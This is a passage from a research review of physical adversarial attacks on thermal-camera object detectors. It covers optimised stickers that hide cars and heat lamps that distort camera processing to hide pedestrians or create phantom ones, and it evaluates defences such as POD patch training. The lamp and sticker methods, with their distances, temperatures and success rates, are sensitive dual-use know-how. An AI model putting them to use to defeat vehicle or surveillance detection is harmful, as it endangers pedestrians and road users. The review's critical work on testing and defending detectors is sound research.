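Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, argue that a pattern of high- and low-emissivity materials keeps its relative contrast when the temperature changes, because the radiation from every part scales with T⁴. This is true of emitted radiation, but their model ignores reflected radiation because it assumes the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. A car left overnight in a garage is no warmer than the walls, so the contrast disappears. Huang and colleagues tested their patches only on datasets and in simulation, so they have not checked the assumption on a cold car.

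### How the car stickers work

The 2024 sticker study describes the first infrared attack on real cars, and its lead author also led the work on the bulb board and the "QR code" clothing. The researchers began by photographing a Mercedes-Benz A200L with a thermal camera while its engine was running. They pasted the photographs onto a 3D model of the car so that the optimiser could use views of it from any direction and distance.

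As with a patch of insulation, the optimiser can change only each sticker's outline and position. To set the outline, the method deforms a three-dimensional mesh, a closed surface made of small flat faces, and uses its shadow as the sticker's shape. The optimiser can change the mesh, the angle at which it casts the shadow, and the shadow's position on the car.

Left to itself, the optimiser would pull the mesh into spikes. The researchers prevent this by moving it through a small number of control points, each of which drags the nearby surface along. They also add four smoothness terms to the objective:

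L = L_det + w₁L_norm + w₂L_edge + w₃L_chamfer + w₄L_Laplace

L_det is the detector's confidence that the rendered image contains an object. The next four terms penalise sharp angles between neighbouring faces, long edges, departure from a sphere, and general unevenness. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each of these terms counts. During optimisation, the method randomly varies the outline, shade and position to allow for errors in cutting and sticking. It produces five shapes spread over the doors, roof, bonnet and rear.

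Zhu and colleagues derive flat sticker shapes from a three-dimensional mesh. They argue that flat methods need extra rules, for example to stop an outline from crossing itself, and that these rules exclude good solutions. Their method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.31% on their car model, compared with 14.97% for an adapted version of the single insulating patch (AIP) and 20.06% for another adapted method. Randomly shaped stickers reached 18.26%, more than the adapted AIP. AIP was probably a poor fit for the new task, and the comparison doesn't settle whether the mesh accounts for the stickers' success.

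### Results on rendered cars

The digital test covered all horizontal angles, every height from level to directly overhead, and distances of 1 to 8 metres. The optimiser had access only to Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had trained further on FLIR images. The other six detectors are therefore black-box tests. These are the shares of cars that each detector missed at a confidence threshold of 0.6:

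| Detector | No sticker | Random shapes | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.10% | 18.26% | 96.31% |
| RetinaNet | 4.49% | 17.07% | 86.83% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 18.86% | 23.95% | 73.35% |
| Libra R-CNN | 16.47% | 28.74% | 79.04% |
| SSD | 15.27% | 45.81% | 95.80% |
| YOLOv3 | 25.15% | 50.00% | 86.52% |
| Deformable DETR | 12.28% | 23.65% | 83.83% |

The scores include cars that the detector would have missed even without stickers. This matters most for YOLOv3, which missed a quarter of the cars that had none. Even so, the pattern transfers well. Deformable DETR missed most of the stickered cars, although it had largely withstood the "QR code" pattern made for YOLOv3. Part of the reason may be that every image shows the same car model, whereas a test on pedestrians includes many different people.

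### Results on real cars

The researchers first put scaled-down stickers on 1:24 model cars, heated the cars with hot water, and filmed them on a turntable from all sides and from above. Faster R-CNN missed 84.86% of the cars with optimised stickers, 35.37% with random ones and 19.08% with none.

They then filmed two full-size A200Ls, one black and one white, in open-air and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25 °C. From 30 videos they took 3,688 images:

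| Engine | No sticker | Random shapes | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
| Off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |

With the engine running, random shapes accounted for only about 6% of the effect once the cars missed without stickers were subtracted, which is strong evidence that the pattern itself matters. In the controlled tests on people, covering or random placement accounted for between a fifth and nearly half of the effect. A car is large, and a few random shapes probably leave enough of its outline, wheels and windows visible for the detector to recognise it.

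The headline figure doesn't reflect the test's limits. The camera's tripod reached only 1 to 2 metres, so the evidence for views from high above comes from renderings and model cars. The researchers had optimised the stickers for the same model of car as the two real ones they tested. The pattern is universal across viewpoints and scenes, but nobody has shown that it works on a van or even on another make of car.

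Leaving the engine off for an hour is also a mild test of cooling, because the bodywork stays warm on a warm, sunny day and the roof still reflects the sky outdoors. A car that has cooled overnight under cover would be a harder case for the attacker.

### Drones, ships and military vehicles

Wei and colleagues also tried AIP on a vehicle. Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector for aerial images that draws tilted boxes, missed the patched vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). It found an unpatched vehicle in the same scene, so the detector was working, but the test included no randomly shaped patch for comparison. According to Zhu and colleagues, who examined the code, the vehicles were model cars and the method optimised a new patch for each image. A model car has no engine and is made of different materials, so this result is weak evidence that the method would hide a full-size vehicle.

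Long and colleagues filmed full-size cars from drones. Each car had a printed board on its roof, and the board's colours warmed unevenly in the sun to form a heat pattern. Their detector combined visible and thermal images, so the test doesn't isolate the pattern's effect on thermal detection. The pattern also needs daylight, whereas thermal cameras are most useful at night.

Work on military vehicles and ships is digital. Osahor and Nasrabadi used the Comanche set of thermal images, which shows ten targets from 72 directions each. They trained a network to tell small crops containing a target from crops of background, with an accuracy above 99%, and then slid it across whole images to find targets. Changing each target's pixels too slightly for a person to notice lowered the network's performance by more than 40%. Nobody could reproduce such fine changes on a real vehicle with heat or film.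 The study didn't test a defence.

Edwards and Rawat (2020), in *Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications*, tested a defence on long-wave infrared images of ships. They trained two classifiers on colour photographs converted to grey as a stand-in for infrared, then attacked the classifiers with small changes to every pixel. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the attacked ship images by 40 percentage points for the smaller network and 58 for the larger one.

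Accuracy on unattacked ships also rose, by 11 and 6 points, although adversarial training often lowers it. Some of the gain may come from more training, since the small network had classified only 49% of its unattacked grey test photographs correctly before. The networks also only had to name what was in the picture, not find it, and they were tested against the same kind of attack used in training. The result therefore gives little reason to expect protection from a large cold shape on a ship's hull.

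Military use is nevertheless a common justification for this research. Chen and colleagues present their switchable panels as a way to help military assets survive on the battlefield, but tested them only on people.

### Could defences made for people protect vehicles?

In the most direct test, from the sticker study, Zhu and colleagues tried five defences on the rendered car: adversarial training, masking pixels, reducing the number of grey levels, JPEG compression, and total variation minimisation, which smooths an image while keeping its strong edges. The attack success rate stayed between 88.83% and 94.81%, even though the attacker hadn't adapted the stickers to the defences. The best defence lowered the rate by less than eight points. Four of the five alter the image before detection and work best against fine noise, whereas a sticker is a large, even area that smoothing or compression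 barely changes.

A defence that helps with people may do much less for cars. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that total variation minimisation reduced AIP's success rate against Faster R-CNN from 86.7% to 47.7% on images of pedestrians. In the car study, the same defence with the same type of detector left the attack's success rate above 88%. The two studies used different patterns and images, so the type of target may not be the only reason for the difference.

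Wei, Kang and colleagues' own defence, DIFFender, did far better on pedestrians and reduced the rate to 17.2%. It uses an image-generating model to find the patch and paint over it. In principle that could work on any target, but part of its tuning for infrared rewards repaired images in which neighbouring pixels have similar temperatures. This suits a person in a coat better than a car, which has a hot bonnet, cold windows and bright reflections even without stickers. On a car, the defence might remove real features along with the stickers. The infrared version was tested only on people.

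Retraining the detector looks more promising, partly because cars are rigid. A defender could use a three-dimensional infrared model, like the attacker's, to render patterned cars from every angle as training images. The defender would need models of many vehicles, both hot and cold. Training on random shapes may not be enough, since the detector already finds almost all real cars that carry them, so training on them would correct few errors. Training on optimised patterns would address the weakness more directly.

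One encouraging figure for adversarial training on vehicles comes from *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, where Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that uses paired visible and thermal images from drones. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 52.1%, while two methods that clean up the image or the network's features lowered it by only about four or five percentage points. However, the attack works partly by shifting the vehicle's thermal image away from its visible one in the stored files, and a sticker on a real vehicle cannot do this.

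No study described here has tested a defence on footage of a real vehicle carrying a heat pattern. A first test would be easy, because the sticker researchers already have thousands of images of real cars with optimised stickers, random stickers and none. Running existing defences on those images would show whether they help a detector find the hidden cars and how many ordinary cars they cause it to miss. Testing an attacker who adapts to the defence would require new stickers and more filming.

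## Can a heat source mislead the camera before the detector runs?

A heat pattern changes how its wearer looks to the camera, but a hot object can also hide a person standing metres away. A thermal camera processes its readings before the detector receives an image, and one very hot object can disrupt that processing across the whole frame. The object can also leave a false person in the image after it has gone.

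### From raw readings to a grey image

The elements of a thermal sensor respond slightly differently to the same radiation, which gives an uncorrected image a fixed grain. Cameras remove the grain by non-uniformity correction, which applies a separate gain g and offset o to each pixel:

corrected value = g × raw value + o

The manufacturer measures these numbers at the factory, but they drift as the camera's temperature changes. FLIR (2021), in the datasheet for its Boson camera, describes two ways to update them. A shutter can close in front of the sensor for less than a second, so every element views a uniform surface. By default this happens at least every five minutes. Or software can estimate the errors from the moving scene without interrupting the video, which suits a car.

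Estimating the camera's errors from the scene works badly when an object stays still. In *Minimizing The "ghosting" Artifact In Scene-based Nonuniformity Correction*, Harris and Chiang (1998) explained that such an object "burns in" to the correction and can remain visible for thousands of images after it has left. In *Scene-Based Nonuniformity Correction with Reduced Ghosting Using a Gated LMS Algorithm*, Hardie, Baxley and colleagues (2009) added that an extremely hot or cold object can skew the estimates even if it appears only briefly.

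The camera then has to fit thousands of possible values into 256 shades of grey, a step called equalisation. The simplest method is linear:

grey level = 255 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a street scene ranges from 15 to 35 °C, with a background at 18 °C and a person whose clothing reads 31 °C. The 13-degree gap takes up 13/20 of the scale, or about 166 grey levels. If a lamp at 240 °C comes into view, the range grows from 20 degrees to 225, and the same gap takes up about 15 levels. Each level now covers almost 0.9 °C instead of 0.08 °C.

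This example assumes that the camera's values are proportional to temperature. If they follow the radiation at 10 micrometres, the hot lamp takes up even more of the scale and the gap shrinks to about 8 levels. Saturation would widen the gap, to about 32 levels for a sensor that reads everything above 120 °C as 120 °C.

FLIR's *Basic AGC for radiometric Lepton images* warns about this weakness with the example of a firefighter looking for a person near a fire, and recommends histogram equalisation instead. That method gives more grey levels to values that many pixels share, so a small hot object gets few of them. *Plateau equalization algorithm for real-time display of high-quality infrared imagery* (Vickers, 1996) sets out plateau equalisation, which limits how much any one value counts so that a large, even area such as the sky doesn't take most of the scale. Plateau equalisation is common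 in automotive cameras, and *Scene-based algorithm for improved FLIR performance* (Gruben, Neiswander and colleagues, 2000) describes a version for a military targeting pod.

### Hiding a pedestrian with a lamp

*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a heat source could exploit these steps. The tests used three cameras (the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130) and three detectors trained further on FLIR images (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN). The heat source was a cheap ceramic lamp that reaches 240 °C and gives off no visible light. The attacker needs some knowledge of the camera's processing but no access to the camera or the detector.

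In the laboratory, a lamp three metres from the T2S lowered a pedestrian's grey level by up to 91%. The drop from 166 levels to 15 in the worked example is also 91%. The formula the researchers fitted to the T2S is the linear one above, multiplied by 0.83. The pedestrian's position made no difference, as expected when one formula applies to the whole frame. With the lamp 20 metres away, the drop was 50%, probably because the camera no longer registers a small, distant lamp at its full temperature.

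For the digital test, the researchers added recordings of the lamp to raw FLIR images and converted the result with the linear formula. With the lamp at 150 °C, the mAP for pedestrians fell from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN to below 0.1 for all three. Cars were harder to hide, and YOLOv8 kept an mAP of up to 0.25 for them even at 240 °C. Because the researchers applied the linear formula to every image, the test measures how much detection suffers when a camera behaves linearly, but not how often it does so.

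Other equalisation methods reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With CLAHE, which adjusts contrast separately in each part of the image, the detectors missed 66–81% of pedestrians. With BBHE, which equalises the darker and brighter halves of the scale separately, they missed 72–87%.

Outdoors, a pedestrian crossed 5 to 12 metres in front of the cameras with the lamp 5 metres away. All three detectors found the pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the lamp. With the lamp, they never found the pedestrian in images from the Boson or the T2S. Detection was better in images from the XK-C130, whose equalisation method is proprietary, but Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian at most 46% of the time at night. The results were similar by day.

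The researchers had set the Boson's plateau limit to make its equalisation linear, so its result is a worst case. Another setting might do better, but it is unclear which. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that equalisation becomes linear when the limit is too high to take effect, and they calculate that this would happen in 19% of FLIR images at a limit of 2,500 and 32% at 3,500. FLIR says the opposite in an older note on its cameras, where a low limit makes the method close to linear. FLIR's *Why does a thermal image suddenly turn bright or dark* suggests raising the limit to reduce sudden changes when a new object appears. The measured losses are the same whoever is right, but an operator should test a camera with a hot object in view before relying on either account.

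### Creating a person who is not there

The same lamp can create false obstacles by burning a shape into the non-uniformity correction. If a hot object stays in view while the camera updates its offsets, the camera treats part of the heat as sensor error and subtracts it. Once the object has gone, the camera keeps subtracting, and a dark shape remains until a later update. The T2S behaved like a moving average:

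Iₜ = ωI_new + (1 − ω)Iₜ₋₁

Here Iₜ is the running estimate, I_new is the latest image, and the weight ω is about 0.2. The shape therefore darkens gradually and can appear after the attack has ended. In static night tests, it triggered false pedestrian detections in up to 100% of images from the T2S and XK-C130, and in 90% of images from the Boson about two minutes after the update. Hot daytime surfaces slowed the attack, and the Boson's rate fell to 73%.

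Reflections inside the lens can also produce a false person. A bright source reflects between lens surfaces and appears again on the opposite side of the image centre. If the centre is at (x₀, y₀) and the source at (xₛ, yₛ), the reflection appears at (2x₀ − xₛ, 2y₀ − yₛ). In ordinary cameras such reflections usually take the shape of the aperture, but in the Boson they kept the shape of the source, so a human-shaped source produced a human-shaped reflection. Faster R-CNN detected this reflection as a person in every static outdoor test. Bhupathiraju and colleagues add in their talk slides that reflections in the other two cameras were too weak to trigger a detection.

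The researchers also tested the attacks on moving vehicles. The ranges cover the three detectors:

| Camera | Pedestrian missed, car at 40 km/h | Burned-in false person, car at 40 km/h | Reflected false person, robot at 2.5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% | 24–76% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% | Too weak |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% | Too weak |

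The reflection attack is the least practical of the three because the small lamp had to be within about two metres of the camera, and its reflection moves when the vehicle moves. Hiding a pedestrian is easier because the lamp can be almost anywhere in view. The driving test began 50 metres away, but the pedestrian stood still beside the lamp and the scenes were controlled.

### Do the headline figures hold up?

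*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of thermal attacks on self-driving cars, repeats four figures from the study's abstract: mAP drops of about 50% for pedestrian detection and 45% for detectors that combine visible and thermal images, up to 100% of pedestrians missed, and a 91% success rate at creating false obstacles.

The last two figures match the road tests only for the worst-affected cameras. The 91% comes from the T2S, and the Boson's rate was much lower. The 50% is smaller than the relative loss in the digital tests, where every detector lost at least two thirds of its pedestrian mAP.

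The 45% doesn't match any single result in the paper. The researchers tested a version of Faster R-CNN that takes both thermal and visible images as input, and DAMSDet, which merges features from each. Both had a pedestrian mAP of at least 0.94 before the attack. With the lamp added to the thermal image and the visible image unchanged, mAP fell by 0.80 for Faster R-CNN and by 0.31 for DAMSDet. The effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of detector, which a single average doesn't show.

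False people also fooled the combined detectors. Burned-in shapes succeeded in up to 69.7% of images against Faster R-CNN and 56.4% against DAMSDet. Reflections reached 91.1% and 98.0%, respectively. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute DAMSDet's high rate to its design, which favours thermal features on the assumption that the visible image may be too dark to help.

### Repairing the camera's processing

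Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a separate repair for each weakness. Their repair for equalisation finds the sharp spike that a hot source produces in the histogram of pixel values and leaves it out when computing the grey scale. They tested it on 100 images at each of four distances, with a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. With the repair, Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. They also state in the introduction that the repair cuts the mAP drop from 50% to 4%, but their detailed results include only these detection rates.

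To measure the method's side effects, the researchers applied it to 565 FLIR images with harmless heat sources such as sunlight. The results closely resembled normally processed images, with a structural similarity of 0.96 out of 1. That score doesn't measure whether a detector finds as many people and cars in them. Leaving hot values out of the scale may also erase detail within hot objects, such as an engine or exhaust.

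The repair for burned-in shapes counts how many images in a row a pixel's offset has been rising, and pauses the correction when the count passes a limit (600 images for the Boson). It removed the false shape from a Boson recording. When the researchers filmed a real pedestrian standing in view for five minutes, the correction paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, and Faster R-CNN still detected the pedestrian with 92% confidence. Hardie and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea, stopping updates when a pixel's surroundings weren't changing. Their version greatly reduced burn-in but took slightly longer to remove the sensor's own grain.

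A mechanical shutter might help too, because a hot object outside can't affect a correction made while the shutter is closed. But the Boson also runs scene-based correction by default, so a shutter may not be enough.

To suppress reflections, the method looks for areas hot enough to cause one, at about 80 °C or more, and darkens the matching area on the opposite side of the image. It suppressed every false person in the test. People are too cool to trigger it, but it could darken a real pedestrian who appears opposite a hot exhaust in the image. The researchers didn't report testing this case.

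The three repairs need to work together because a hot lamp that compresses the grey scale also makes its own reflection fainter, so a camera with better equalisation shows stronger reflections. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested each repair against the original attack, but not against an attacker who knew its limits. An obvious next test would be to use a heat source that stays just below those limits.

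Manufacturers would have to make most of these changes, because the processing runs inside the camera. The researchers have told the makers of the tested cameras about the weaknesses. According to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked*, Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, doesn't expect to hear back from them.

Aaryan and Zhou point out that such repairs can still miss heat sources that look physically plausible. Insulating clothing and cold packs, for example, produce neither a spike of extreme heat nor a reflection, so a camera with all three repairs would pass their patterns to the detector unchanged.

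### Why retraining the detector may not be enough

If two temperatures become the same shade of grey, no detector can tell them apart, however it was trained. In the worked example, the person still differs from the background by about 15 grey levels, and a detector trained on low-contrast images might learn to find the person's outline. On a warm night, the person might be only 2 °C warmer than the background. The lamp would then reduce the contrast between them from about 25 grey levels to two, which noise could easily hide.

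Bhupathiraju and colleagues didn't retrain a detector on images affected by the lamp, so nobody knows how much accuracy retraining could recover. YOLOv8's accuracy fell more gradually than that of the other detectors as the lamp got hotter. The researchers suggest this is because its original training included changes in brightness and contrast. Its pedestrian mAP still ended below 0.1.

Results on unattacked images also suggest that training can't fully make up for poor processing. In *Thermal Chameleon*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained detectors separately on several conversions of the same FLIR images. YOLOX, another single-pass detector, had an mAP of 40.7% to 54.0% across the standard 8-bit conversions. It did worse, at 37.9%, on raw values scaled to the sensor's full range, because the useful differences fill only a small part of that range. With a small added network that learned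 its own conversion from the raw data, it reached 56.0%. Raw data therefore helps only if the detector has a good way to use it.

False people pose a different problem because the processing has added something to the image instead of removing it. A detector trained to ignore dark human shapes might also ignore real people in insulating coats. But a burned-in shape can be distinguished from a real person because it stays on the same pixels while the vehicle turns and the scene moves. A detector that handles each image separately can't use this difference, but a system that compares successive images could, and Aaryan and Zhou recommend checks for consistency over time.

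Operators who can't change the camera may be able to take its 16-bit output and equalise it themselves. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) notes that most image enhancement is irreversible and that automated detection systems use raw output instead. On the Boson, however, the 16-bit output comes after the lens and the non-uniformity correction, so it would still contain reflections and burned-in shapes.

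## How much does training on random patches help?

Insulating clothing and cold packs do not disrupt the camera's processing, so a defence against them has to act on the finished image or on the detector. The easiest such defence is augmentation, because most heat patterns appear in a thermal image as coarse blocks in one or two shades of grey, and a developer can easily paste similar blocks into training images.

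Strack and colleagues turned this idea into patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), which they present as the first defence designed for infrared patch attacks. The paper appeared in September 2023, and they revised it twice in 2024. Some scores changed a lot between versions, which affects how well the results support the paper's conclusions.

### How POD trains a detector

POD changes the training images and adds a second kind of object for the detector to find. For each training image, the software does the following:

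1. It picks a random number of patches.
2. It makes each patch a square of random size and puts it in a random place.
3. It fills each patch in one of three ways, chosen at random.
4. It labels each patch with a box of the class "patch".

A zero-valued patch is plain black, like very good insulation seen in infrared. An inverted patch replaces each grey level v with 255 − v, so a warm chest turns dark but keeps its texture, and a cold wall turns bright. A noise patch gives every pixel a random shade, a pattern nobody could reproduce with thermal materials.

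The patches can appear anywhere in the image, including on people and on empty road, so a patch alone is not evidence that a person is there. The patches don't imitate any particular attack. Strack and colleagues expect random patches to come close to any pattern an attacker can make, because heat patterns are so coarse.

During training, errors on people count for more than errors on patches. In its basic form, the weighted classification loss for a labelled object is

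L = −w log p

where p is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class, and w is 0.9 for a person and 0.1 for a patch. If the detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.62 for a person and 0.07 for a patch.

### What POD achieved

Strack and colleagues trained YOLOv5 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on 1,169 FLIR images, with and without POD, and repeated each experiment five times. The test set had 84 images with 154 people, all larger than 120 pixels.

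Strack and colleagues tested four kinds of patch, all drawn into stored images. The first was random noise. The second, AdvPatch, was developed by Thys and colleagues for visible light. Its fine texture can't be made in heat, so it was a deliberately severe test. The third, HCB, uses a grid of hot and cold packs. The fourth, AIP, from Wei and colleagues, is a single insulating patch with an optimised shape and position. Strack and colleagues tested AIP on 97 cropped images from CVC-14.

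The revised paper gives these APs for finding people:

| Test | Standard training | POD |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Random noise | 0.644 | 0.808 |
| AdvPatch | 0.207 | 0.790 |
| HCB | 0.362 | 0.764 |
| AIP (CVC-14) | 0.501 | 0.913 |

The gains under attack are far larger than the variation between training runs. For HCB, POD raised the mean by 0.40, while the standard deviation over the five runs was 0.14 with standard training and 0.04 with POD.

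The gain on unattacked images is much less certain. A rise of 0.016 corresponds to two or three people out of 154. The five runs measure how much results vary between training runs, but they all use the same test images, so they don't measure how much results would vary with other images. If AP were simply the share of people found, a score of 0.76 on 154 people would have a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

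Still, clean AP also rose in the earlier version, from 0.892 to 0.911, and on the CVC-14 crops, from 0.891 to 0.965, so there is no sign that POD lowers clean accuracy. Strack and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise partly hidden people makes a detector rely on more varied features. The small training set may be another reason, since extra variety helps most when images are scarce. Zhao and colleagues had 7,873 training images from the same FLIR collection for their pedestrian test, and a detector trained on that many might gain less.

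POD's AP against AIP may also overstate how many people it would find in use. A crop with a single person contains few false detections that could score higher than that person, so AP can stay high even when the person's score is low. The Fourier shape, for example, barely changed YOLOv3's AP but hid most people at ordinary thresholds. POD clearly helped, since AIP lowered the standard detector's AP to 0.50 on the same crops. But Strack and colleagues report only AP, so it is unknown how many people POD would find at the threshold an operator uses.

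### Which random patches matter?

Strack and colleagues also trained detectors on each type of patch alone and on every combination:

| Patches in training | Noise | AdvPatch | HCB | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-valued only | 0.814 | 0.411 | 0.692 | 0.899 |
| Inverted only | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.924 |
| Noise only | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.926 |
| Inverted and noise | 0.799 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.918 |
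| All three | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.913 |

The choice of training patches hardly matters against AIP. Even training on plain black squares brings AP to 0.90, perhaps because an insulating patch is also a plain dark shape. AdvPatch is the exception. Training on black squares alone leaves AP at 0.41, while any mixture that includes inverted or noise patches brings it to at least 0.77. Strack and colleagues conclude that the training patches need varied texture.

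They also say that the three types work together without conflict, but the HCB results don't fully support this. Adding black squares to inverted patches lowered AP from 0.786 to 0.690. Adding them to noise patches lowered it from 0.729 to 0.669, and adding them to both lowered it from 0.785 to 0.764. The last difference is within the variation between runs, but AP fell in all three comparisons. A developer mainly worried about hot and cold packs could leave out the black squares without lowering AP on these tests.

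### What the patch class adds

The earlier version of the paper compares POD with a variant that sees the same patches but has no "patch" class. It also includes two detectors trained on optimised patches, a method called Adv-POD:

| Training | Time | Noise | AdvPatch | HCB | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 min | 0.335 | 0.123 | 0.451 | 0.606 |
| POD, no patch class | 26 min | 0.753 | 0.236 | 0.800 | 0.831 |
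| POD | 25 min | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| Adv-POD, no patch class | 106 min | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.803 | 0.876 |
| Adv-POD | 105 min | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.697 | 0.737 |

Without the patch class, POD does little better against AdvPatch than standard training does, but adding the class triples its AP. Strack and colleagues suggest that learning to locate patches helps the detector cope with strong patches it has never seen, but they don't test how it does so.

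The benefit may come from YOLOv5's objectness score, which the detector uses for every class. AdvPatch works by lowering that score. When patches count as objects, training raises the score wherever a patch-like texture appears, which counteracts the attack. A detector trained only on black squares would not recognise AdvPatch's texture as a patch, which is consistent with the score of 0.41 in the first table of ablations. If this explanation is right, the benefit may not carry over to YOLOv8 and other detectors that have no objectness score.

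The patch class does not help the detector find people under the two attacks that someone could physically make. With it, AP is the same for HCB and slightly lower for AIP. The class is useful in practice as an alarm, because an operator who sees a "patch" box knows that something odd is covering part of the scene. Strack and colleagues show images in which POD correctly marks the patches, but their tables include scores only for people. An operator would need to know how often a rucksack or a cold shop sign sets off the alarm.

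### Why training on optimised patches did no better

Adv-POD adapts Ad-YOLO, an earlier defence for visible-light cameras, but places patches at random rather than only at the centre of a person. Starting at the fifth epoch, it generates a new AdvPatch every 15 epochs, for a total of seven over 100 epochs. It adds each one to a stored collection and pastes patches from the collection into the training images.

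Generating adversarial patches is slow. Adv-POD took about five times as long as standard training and four times as long as POD, although it optimised only seven patches. Full adversarial training would compute new patches throughout training, and *PBCAT* (2025), a study of visible-light detectors, reports that extending existing patch-based methods to object detection requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

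Despite the extra time, Adv-POD scored lower than POD on every patch in the table. Strack and colleagues think it overfitted because its patch class contained only one kind of patch. The variant without a patch class supports this, since it matched POD against HCB and had the highest score against AIP. But Adv-POD's HCB result varied by 0.13 between runs. The revised paper also rates Adv-POD as effective against all three optimised attacks, whereas the earlier version rated it only partly effective against HCB and AIP. The overfitting may therefore have been specific to those runs.

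The comparison is also weak evidence about training on optimised heat patterns. Adv-POD was trained on AdvPatch, whose texture no thermal material can produce, and never on hot and cold blocks or insulating shapes. POD's black and inverted squares look more like HCB and AIP than AdvPatch does, so POD may have done well because its random patches happened to resemble the physical attacks. If so, the result is useful to a defender but is not evidence that optimised training patches are unnecessary.

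### Are infrared patches weaker than researchers believed?

Strack and colleagues argue that the best infrared patch attacks are less effective than people had thought, because a few minutes of extra training removes most of the damage. In the earlier version, they add that most of the errors HCB still causes under POD come simply from hiding part of the body, since the detector scores similarly against HCB and random noise.

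The noise patch is the natural control for this claim, and it changed a great deal between the versions. In the earlier one, random noise lowered the standard detector's AP to 0.335, which is worse than HCB managed with an optimised pattern. In the revised paper the same control leaves AP at 0.644. The size or placement of the noise patch probably changed. On the revised figures, covering can't account for everything:

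| Patch | AP lost, standard training | AP lost, POD |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 28 points | 13 points |
| HCB | 56 points | 17 points |
| AdvPatch | 71 points | 15 points |

For the standard detector, noise does half as much damage as HCB, which is close to the share that blank boards and random garments had in physical tests. The other half is due to the pattern. POD roughly halves the loss from noise, but it cuts what HCB adds beyond noise from 28 points to 4, and what AdvPatch adds from 44 points to 2. (These subtractions are rough, since the patches may cover different areas and POD saw noise patches in training.)

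POD removes nearly all of the pattern's effect, which is surprising because a method meant to teach a detector about hidden bodies should help most with covering. One explanation is that POD makes the detector insensitive to patterns. The other is that the patterns were made for a different detector. An optimised patch exploits one network's weights, and retraining that network on almost anything can make the patch less effective.

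Strack and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the patches again for the POD detectors. They mention code but don't link to it, so a reader can't easily check. Their description of the AIP test suggests that they reused old patches, because it lists only 97 optimised shapes, one for each image. Five training methods with five runs each would give 25 detectors, and a new set of shapes for each detector would come to 2,425. They could have repeated the attack, at least for AdvPatch, because Adv-POD generates such patches during training.

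If the patches were old ones, POD's scores measure how well it resists an attacker who prepared for an ordinary detector and doesn't know about the defence. POD handles this realistic case well, but the results don't show that infrared patches are weak in general.

### Do digital attacks set an upper bound?

Strack and colleagues justify testing only digitally by arguing that real attacks do less damage, because light and posture change and materials reproduce a pattern imperfectly. By their reasoning, a detector that withstands a patch drawn into an image should also withstand the same patch on a coat.

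This argument holds only if the digital patch is the strongest one against the detector under test. A patch optimised for another detector is not the strongest, and an imperfect physical copy of a pattern made for POD might do more damage than a perfect digital copy of an old one. HCB is also a black-box search over a few blocks, so even a repeated HCB attack would not show the most damage that someone with access to the detector's internals could do.

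It also depends on the stored images being at least as favourable to the attacker as the real scene. Physical tests have produced counterexamples. The universal cold patches (UPPA) that Hu and colleagues made succeeded much more often in the physical test than in the digital one. AIP did about as well in a physical test from the front as it had in stored images, and the later journal version of that study, *Infrared Adversarial Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, reports physical success rates above 90% against both pedestrian and vehicle detectors. The filming conditions were probably easy, but an attacker can also choose easy conditions.

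The assumption that thermal patches must be simple is also becoming less reliable. *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes patches built from equal-sized grey blocks of materials that radiate differently, so a passive pattern is no longer limited to bare and insulated areas. POD's result against AdvPatch suggests that it could handle richer textures, provided it can also handle patches designed to defeat it.

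### What later studies found

Yong and colleagues partly agree that early infrared patches were weak, because their success depended on a high detection threshold. They blame the shape-search methods, not the limits of thermal materials, and their own Fourier shapes are much stronger.

Yong and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a follow-up test of POD. They trained YOLOv3 for one more epoch on people covered with rectangles, triangles, ellipses, stars and other simple shapes, then optimised new Fourier shapes against the retrained detector. The new shapes still hid people, and the researchers conclude that training on simple shapes alone doesn't stop the attack. Training on optimised Fourier shapes, covered in a later section, worked better.

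This result raises doubts about POD but doesn't refute it, because either the lighter training or the stronger attack could explain the failure. The training lasted one epoch, compared with POD's 100, and included no patch class, inverted patches or noise. The attack was also stronger than any POD was tested against, since it used the detector's internals to fit a shape to each image.

Zhao and colleagues cite POD as an earlier infrared defence but leave it out of their main comparisons. Their method, described in the next section, kept an AP of 36% against AIP, compared with POD's 91%. These figures don't show which defence is better, because the tests differed. Zhao and colleagues attacked YOLOv8 on FLIR street images where it had performed well before the attack, while Strack and colleagues attacked YOLOv5 on crops of single pedestrians.

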